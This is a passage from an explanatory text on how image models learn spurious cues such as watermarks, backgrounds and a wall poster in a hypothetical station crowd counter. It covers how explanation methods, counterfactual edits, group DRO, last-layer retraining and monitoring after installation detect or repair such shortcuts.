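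### Cues that the user does not suspect

The cue in the wolf experiment was easy to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would also help someone who did not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class, such as a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a slight background blur.

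To check whether a network relied on the tag as a cue, the researchers added the tag to images of other classes and counted how often the network's answer switched to the class associated with it. They called a network faulty if its answer switched more than 85 per cent of the time and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time. They then gave both kinds of network images with the tag and scored how closely each heat map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match.

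| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. All four methods highlighted the tag whether the network relied on it or ignored it. On the dogs, the scores were nearly the same in both cases, and plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal network. Guided Backprop had the highest scores in every column, as expected of a method that outlines whatever is in the picture. An engineer who sees a bright tag on one of these maps therefore cannot safely conclude that the network used it.

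The blur was even harder to detect, and none of the heat-map methods reliably revealed it. Images without the cue helped little, even when the cue was the tag, because a heat map can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. An engineer working with an unfamiliar collection may not know which images to look at.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much the model's answer depends on a concept chosen by the user, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

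| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (answers only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the model's rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. The explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that rates a model 3 might well use it.

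*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It proposed a score for how well an explanation method does this, which can be used to compare heat maps with other kinds of explanation. Such a score can help engineers choose a method, but they would still have to notice the cue and recognise it as a fault.

### Several shortcuts in one collection

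A model may use different shortcuts on different images, and averaging heat maps over a whole collection can hide this. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) groups heat maps as SpRAy does, but first tries to separate the shortcut from the legitimate evidence.

Their method compares three models on each image. The first is the model under examination. The second predicts the suspected attribute, such as the background in Waterbirds, and the third predicts the ordinary label after training on data where the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated. Software divides each model's heat map into a grid and ranks the squares by brightness. It then removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can account for and measures how well the other two agree on the rest:

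shortcut score = correlation(examined model − part explained by balanced model, attribute model − part explained by balanced model)

If the two models' rankings of the squares agree strongly, the examined model is probably using the parts of the image where the attribute is visible. The software also records how much each square contributes to the agreement score, and groups images with similar patterns. These patterns need careful reading, because a square can also add to the score when both models rank it unusually low.

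The researchers tested this on five collections, including Waterbirds and CelebA, after strengthening the spurious correlations in the training data. In CelebA, the method located the legitimate evidence for hair colour mainly in the hair and the shortcut mainly lower in the picture. For one model, the ten most typical images in one group included nine men and eight blond people, and the model got nine of the ten wrong. In every collection, the groups also helped predict errors on new images. The 20 per cent of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20 per cent of the errors.

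Masking the regions that the method had marked as legitimate evidence usually lowered accuracy more than random masking did. Masking the shortcut regions had a weaker and less consistent effect. Adjusting the features inside the model worked better. Weakening the shortcut regions while strengthening the legitimate ones generally narrowed the accuracy gap between groups.

This method helps engineers find where in the picture a known attribute matters and which images it affects. It doesn't reveal unknown cues, because the engineers must already have labels for the attribute and enough data to train the balanced model. The station's existing photographs could not provide balanced data.

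### Changing one thing in the picture

A counterfactual edit changes one element of an image and keeps the rest fixed. If the model's answer changes, the edit caused it. This makes an edit stronger evidence than a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues used edits to establish which of their networks were faulty before they tested any explanations.

Suppose 10 people are on the platform, all in front of the poster, and both signals in the linear model are exactly right. The fitted weights then give the effect of each edit.

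| Edit | People signal | Poster signal | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole poster | 10 | 50 | +33.9 |
| Erase five people but keep the poster behind them hidden | 5 | 10 | −0.4 |
| Add five people clear of the poster | 15 | 10 | +0.4 |
| Erase five people and paint in the poster behind them | 5 | 5 | −4.6 |

Covering the poster raises the poster signal to 50, where it levels off. The model's count rises by about 34, although the number of people is unchanged. Erasing half of the passengers lowers the count by less than 0.5. These edits show that the count depends on the poster and hardly at all on the people.

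The last edit in the table would mislead the engineers because it changes both cues at once, removing passengers and uncovering more of the poster. The count falls by nearly five, as it would for a model that counts people. This edit produces the most natural picture, and the engineers would get it by default, because photo software that removes people usually fills the gap with whatever was probably behind them. To keep the poster hidden, they could put a suitcase or a plain shape where each passenger stood.

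Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the effect of the copyright mark by editing pictures. When they removed it from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse until they added the mark. These edits are convincing because adding and removing the mark had opposite effects, and because the error is specific. An edit that only confused the classifier would have been unlikely to make it label a car as a horse. The neural network's stable output also suggests that removing the mark did not damage the rest of the picture. But these are only a few examples. A rate over many images, like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, would show how often the mark decides the classifier's output.

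Swapping the whole background is useful when the engineers suspect the scene but not a particular object in it. They could cut out the 10 passengers and paste them into a photograph of another platform. If the count jumps, they can put back the original bench, lights and poster one at a time to see which restores the original count. To control for the rough edges left by cutting and pasting, they should also paste the passengers into another photograph of their own platform, much as Xiao and colleagues did with backgrounds from the same class.

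Image generators can make smoother edits, but they may change more than the engineers asked for. Replacing the poster could also alter the lighting or the passengers' faces. Yang and colleagues' generated pictures had this weakness. Editing software may also compress the file differently, and some encoders are sensitive to compression. Saving the unedited photograph with the same software makes the comparison fairer.

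Crude edits have the opposite problem, because a grey rectangle on a station wall is unlike anything in the training photographs. The model may respond to the strange rectangle instead of the missing poster. Achara and colleagues give this warning about their own masking results. As a control, the engineers could put a rectangle of the same size on a bare part of the wall, where it should make little difference. They could also cover the poster in several ways, such as with grey, tiles copied from the wall and a different poster. If the count rises by about 34 each time, the strangeness of any one covering is probably not the cause. The engineers could also hang a different poster over the real one for a few minutes and take new photographs, which requires no editing software.

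An edit that doesn't change the model's output is weaker evidence, because the model may also use a second cue. If the lighting in Dietterich's insect photographs had also changed from day to day, the classifier's output might have stayed the same after the bubbles were removed.

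## Repairing the model and checking it in use

If edits to the photographs show that the model's count depends on the poster, the most direct repair is to retrain the model on photographs in which the poster is unrelated to the size of the crowd.

### Breaking the link in the data

Suppose the engineers take the poster down for a random share of the photographs and refit the linear model. As before, the poster signal reads 50 when the wall is bare.

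| Photographs with the poster down | Weight on people | Weight on poster | Typical error, poster up | Typical error, poster down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.8 people | 27.0 people |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 5.0 people | 11.5 people |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.09 | 6.6 people | 7.2 people |

Taking the poster down for a tenth of the training photographs cuts the weight the model gives it by more than half, because relying on the poster produces very large errors when the wall is bare. The repaired model is less accurate when the poster is up, so it would look worse on a held-out test from the old collection. Only a better head detector would reduce errors both with and without the poster, and the new mix of photographs would give a deep network a stronger training signal to learn one.

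A deep network could also learn to read the poster when it is up and count heads only when the wall is bare. It would do well in both conditions and still miscount a crowd standing clear of the poster. The engineers therefore need to vary how much of the poster is visible, independently of the number of people. They could collect 1,000 new photographs as follows:

1. Prepare five walls (the old poster, three other posters and a bare wall) and three camera positions, which makes 15 combinations.
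2. Use each combination for two days, in shuffled order, and take about 33 photographs a day between opening and closing.
3. Several times a day, cover a randomly chosen part of the wall with plain paper.
4. For some photographs, ask staff to stand at one end of the platform, clear of the poster. Take others with nobody there.
5. Mark every head with a dot instead of recording only the total.
6. Set aside all the photographs of one wall for testing, which is about 200, and train on the other 800. Then repeat the training with one camera position set aside instead.

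Without the shuffling, a wall that was bare only at weekends would become a cue for a quiet platform. The paper matters because passengers block the view of any poster, so a network could learn a separate rule for each of the four posters. Moving the camera changes where the wall appears and how large people look, which makes rules tied to particular pixels less reliable.

If the station can't change its wall, the engineers could alter the backgrounds with software. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) compared several backgrounds for the Waterbirds training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

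| Training images | Tested on birds in scenes | Tested on birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Training on grey backgrounds barely helped with birds in scenes, probably because the network was never trained to ignore a background. Varying the background worked much better. Masking the background could still work if the station also masked every photograph before counting, but the counter would then depend on software to separate people from the wall reliably.

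### Training for the worst group

When new photographs are hard to get, engineers can change the training procedure to make more of the few conflicting images they have. Sagawa and colleagues used a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of minimising the average loss over all images, it chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

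minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)

Here L₁ is the average loss on group 1, and so on for all m groups. Suppose a classifier that relies on the poster has a loss of 0.1 on aligned photographs and 1.2 on conflicting ones, while another has 0.2 on both. If 95 per cent of the photographs are aligned, the first has an average loss of 0.155 and the second 0.2, so ordinary training favours the first. Group DRO favours the second because its worst group loss is 0.2, compared with 1.2 for the first.

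The table shows worst-group accuracy on new images for the three training settings described earlier.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference to a fully trained network. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss in any group, so the method has little to improve. The penalty and early stopping prevent memorisation, and group DRO then determines which errors remain. Average accuracy fell by no more than about three points in any of these comparisons.

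The method needs a group label for every training image. Somebody at the station would have to go through 800 photographs and record whether the poster gave the right answer in each. The model doesn't need these labels once it is in use.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found a repair that needs far fewer group labels. They train the network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a small set of images, with equal numbers from every group. As with the layer fitted to CLIP, a classifier's last layer determines how much the object and the background each count, so engineers can change the balance without retraining the rest of the network.

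The researchers built this set by keeping every image from the smallest group and randomly drawing the same number from each of the other groups. They fitted the new layer ten times on different random draws and averaged the weights. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
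| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| New last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

The new layer did about as well as group DRO, although it used group labels only for a separate validation set. Both repairs lowered average accuracy, which a model can raise by using the background.

These results also qualify the earlier evidence on simplicity bias. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment that paired digits with harder images. When the digit always matched the label in training, networks relied on it completely, as Shah and colleagues had found. But in two of the three versions, a new last layer could still recover the harder cue from the network's features. The new layer was less successful with cars and trucks, the hardest version, unless the digit sometimes failed to match the label in training.

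A new last layer can't use a feature that the network never learned. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues, each right 95 per cent of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with the cues randomised gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for retraining the whole network. With a pretrained network and a different set of images, the scores were much closer, at 95.7 and 98.2 per cent. The station's engineers should therefore start from a pretrained network if they want to retrain only the last layer, because a network trained only on their 800 photographs may not have learned a good head detector.

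### When another cue takes over

Both methods correct only for the cues in the group labels. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having two cues. They pasted city cars and country cars onto scenes and placed another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The scene and the object each matched the car 95 per cent of the time, so both were misleading in only 0.25 per cent of the training images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the cues were misleading.

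| Training | Labelled cues | Scene misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Scene | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| New last layer | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| New last layer | Scene | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New last layer | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

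When only one cue was labeled, both methods reduced the loss from that cue but increased the loss from the other. The models still did better than before in the worst case, when both cues were misleading.

Li and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the unlabelled cue. Alavi's mathematical model offers another explanation, in which each cue adds to the right answer's score when it is right and subtracts when it is wrong. Suppose a busy-or-quiet classifier gives heads a weight of 1, the poster 1.5 and the lighting 1.2. When only the lighting is misleading, the score is 1 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, and the classifier is right. If the engineers remove its reliance on the poster, the score becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the classifier is wrong. It relies on the lighting as much as before, but the poster no longer offsets the lighting's effect.

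Alavi's experiments support this account. In the test with four cues, 97.6 per cent of the statistically significant changes in accuracy went in the predicted direction. On bird photographs with a misleading background and a watermark, randomising the background in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses using AI tools to draft the proofs, so the theory needs independent checking.

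Some methods try to infer the groups without labels. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats the images it gets wrong as conflicting ones, and gives them more weight when training the final network. In the car experiment, the result depended on how long the first network trained. After one pass through the data, the first network relied mostly on the scene, so the final network lost only 8.1 points when the scene was misleading but 13.3 when the object was. When the first network trained for two passes, the final network lost 23.3 points when the scene was misleading and 5.3 when the object was.

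No method can always identify the intended cue from the training images alone, so the engineers have to specify that they want a count of people. They also have to know about the poster, and a cue can go unnoticed for years even in a heavily studied collection. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to the test images, accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points across the models they tested, while overall accuracy fell by 10.7. The fall could be partly because the watermark covered the object, but that wouldn't explain the rise for cartons.

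*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that most tests of these repairs confirm only that a model avoids a known shortcut. A repaired model that counts people on a platform may pass a test with the poster covered but still rely on shadows.

### More recent repairs

A more recent comparison suggests that the benchmark results are optimistic for small collections. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five repairs on small sets of images with very strong spurious correlations. Many methods were hard to apply because they needed group labels, and grouping heat maps with SpRAy was not a reliable substitute for those labels. The validation sets also had too few conflicting images for choosing the methods' settings. The station would have the same difficulty with its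 10 or so conflicting photographs.

The most consistent method in that study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training set to break the link between the cue and the label. Bender also led the paper that introduced this method, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

Retraining on edited images depends on accurate edits. Alavi describes a system that proposes edits, checks that they preserve the subject and retrains the model on the results. With the benchmarks' own tools for swapping backgrounds and objects, worst-group accuracy reached 93.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 94.1 per cent on the car images. With edits from an image generator, it was 80.0 and 72.0 per cent. That was still better than ordinary training, but only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted edits had changed the background. Edits that change the subject can do more harm.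 In the watermark experiment, the model trained with only the background randomised fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent worst-group accuracy when 5 per cent of the edited training images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label.

Another possibility is to train on a smaller, better-chosen set. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested methods for selecting training examples on ten datasets. One method keeps the examples that are hardest for a first model, which tend to include more conflicting ones. On Waterbirds, networks trained on the hardest 40 per cent had a worst-group accuracy of 74.6 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for a random 40 per cent. On CelebA, the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 58.9 to 38.3 per cent.

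A less biased selection doesn't guarantee a more reliable model. In very small selections with the groups balanced as far as possible, choosing the hardest images from each group worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Hard images can include mislabelled or very unusual ones. At the station, a photograph with a large error might show a crowd standing clear of the poster, or staff might have miscounted the people in it.

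For robots, Sun and colleagues used masks to guide training. People first marked the relevant objects and the robot itself in recorded demonstrations, and a small network learned to predict these masks. During fine-tuning, the robot policy minimised

total loss = action loss + λ × attention loss

where the attention loss measures how far the policy's attention differs from the mask, and λ sets how much this matters. When the two losses pull the weights in opposing directions, the procedure removes the part of the attention update that would interfere with learning the actions. The finished policy works from ordinary camera images and no longer needs the masks.

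The researchers tested this on a real robot with five tasks and 30 trials per task in each condition. Average success rose from 27 to 53 per cent with unfamiliar distractions in the scene, such as socks on the table, and from 60 to 69 per cent in familiar scenes. The masks helped, but the distractions still caused many failures. These weren't crossing tests, so they don't show that the masks removed a learned shortcut. Someone also has to decide what is relevant and mark it, though a crowd counter's masking branch can use the existing head dots instead.

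### Checking the counter after installation

Even a repaired counter may rely on a cue that nobody has found, so the station needs checks that would detect a failure in use. The table shows how quickly each check would have detected the poster's removal with the linear model from before the repair.

| Check | When it would catch the removed poster |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference image | Within about an hour, or on the first night |
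| Hand counts at random times | Almost certainly at the next count |
| A second counter of another kind | Probably within the first hour of service |
| Retest after any change to the scene | Before the counter goes back into use, if somebody reports the work |

Staff photograph the empty platform when they install the counter. Each night, software compares this reference image with a new photograph, corrects for overall brightness and flags large areas that have changed. During the day, it can take the median value of each pixel over an hour of frames. The average crowd of 20 hides about 20 per cent of the poster, so if people move around, most parts of the wall are visible in most frames and the median shows the wall. The reference image should stay fixed until somebody approves a new one, because a continually updated background, like the one at London Bridge, would come to include the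 change.

Nobody has to count people or suspect the poster in particular to run this check. It will also flag changes that don't affect the count, so an alarm should prompt a few hand counts rather than an automatic shutdown. It may miss small changes, such as a different compression setting in the camera.

A nightly count of the closed platform provides another simple test. On the first night after the poster's removal, the old model would report 44 people there. A plot of one day's counts would also show the problem. Nearly all of them would fall between about 43 and 48, whatever the time of day, instead of varying widely with the crowd as they do when the poster is up.

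Staff can measure the error directly by counting people by hand. With the poster down, the linear model is off by more than six people in about 98 per cent of photographs, so checking one photograph chosen at random would almost certainly reveal the problem. Staff who check daily would find it within a day, but with monthly checks it could go unnoticed for a month. They should choose the times at random, because the faulty model can be nearly right at rush hour.

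Slow changes take more counts to detect. In the earlier example of a fading poster, the error grows by 0.85 people a month. If staff count 30 photographs a month, chance variation in the average error is about 2.8 ÷ √30, or 0.5 people. The drift would be hard to distinguish from chance in the first month but fairly clear in the second, when it reaches 1.7 people.

A second counter should use different information, such as the numbers passing through the ticket gates, because another network trained on the same photographs might have learned the same shortcut and would then make similar errors. Suppose the gate count is typically off by eight people. The two counts would normally differ by about 8.5, but removing the poster would add about 25 to the camera's average count. A gap that large over several readings should raise an alarm. Gate counts have their own errors, especially at stations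 where passengers change trains, so the alarm shows that something is wrong but not which count is wrong.

Of these checks, only retesting after a change can catch the fault before the counter gives passengers or staff a wrong figure. Whenever somebody changes a wall, light or camera, the station could keep the counter out of service until it passes a test against new hand counts from photographs. The photographs should include an empty platform, small crowds and large crowds. But the people who replace posters may work for an advertising company and have no reason to tell the engineers, so the station should keep the nightly comparison as well.
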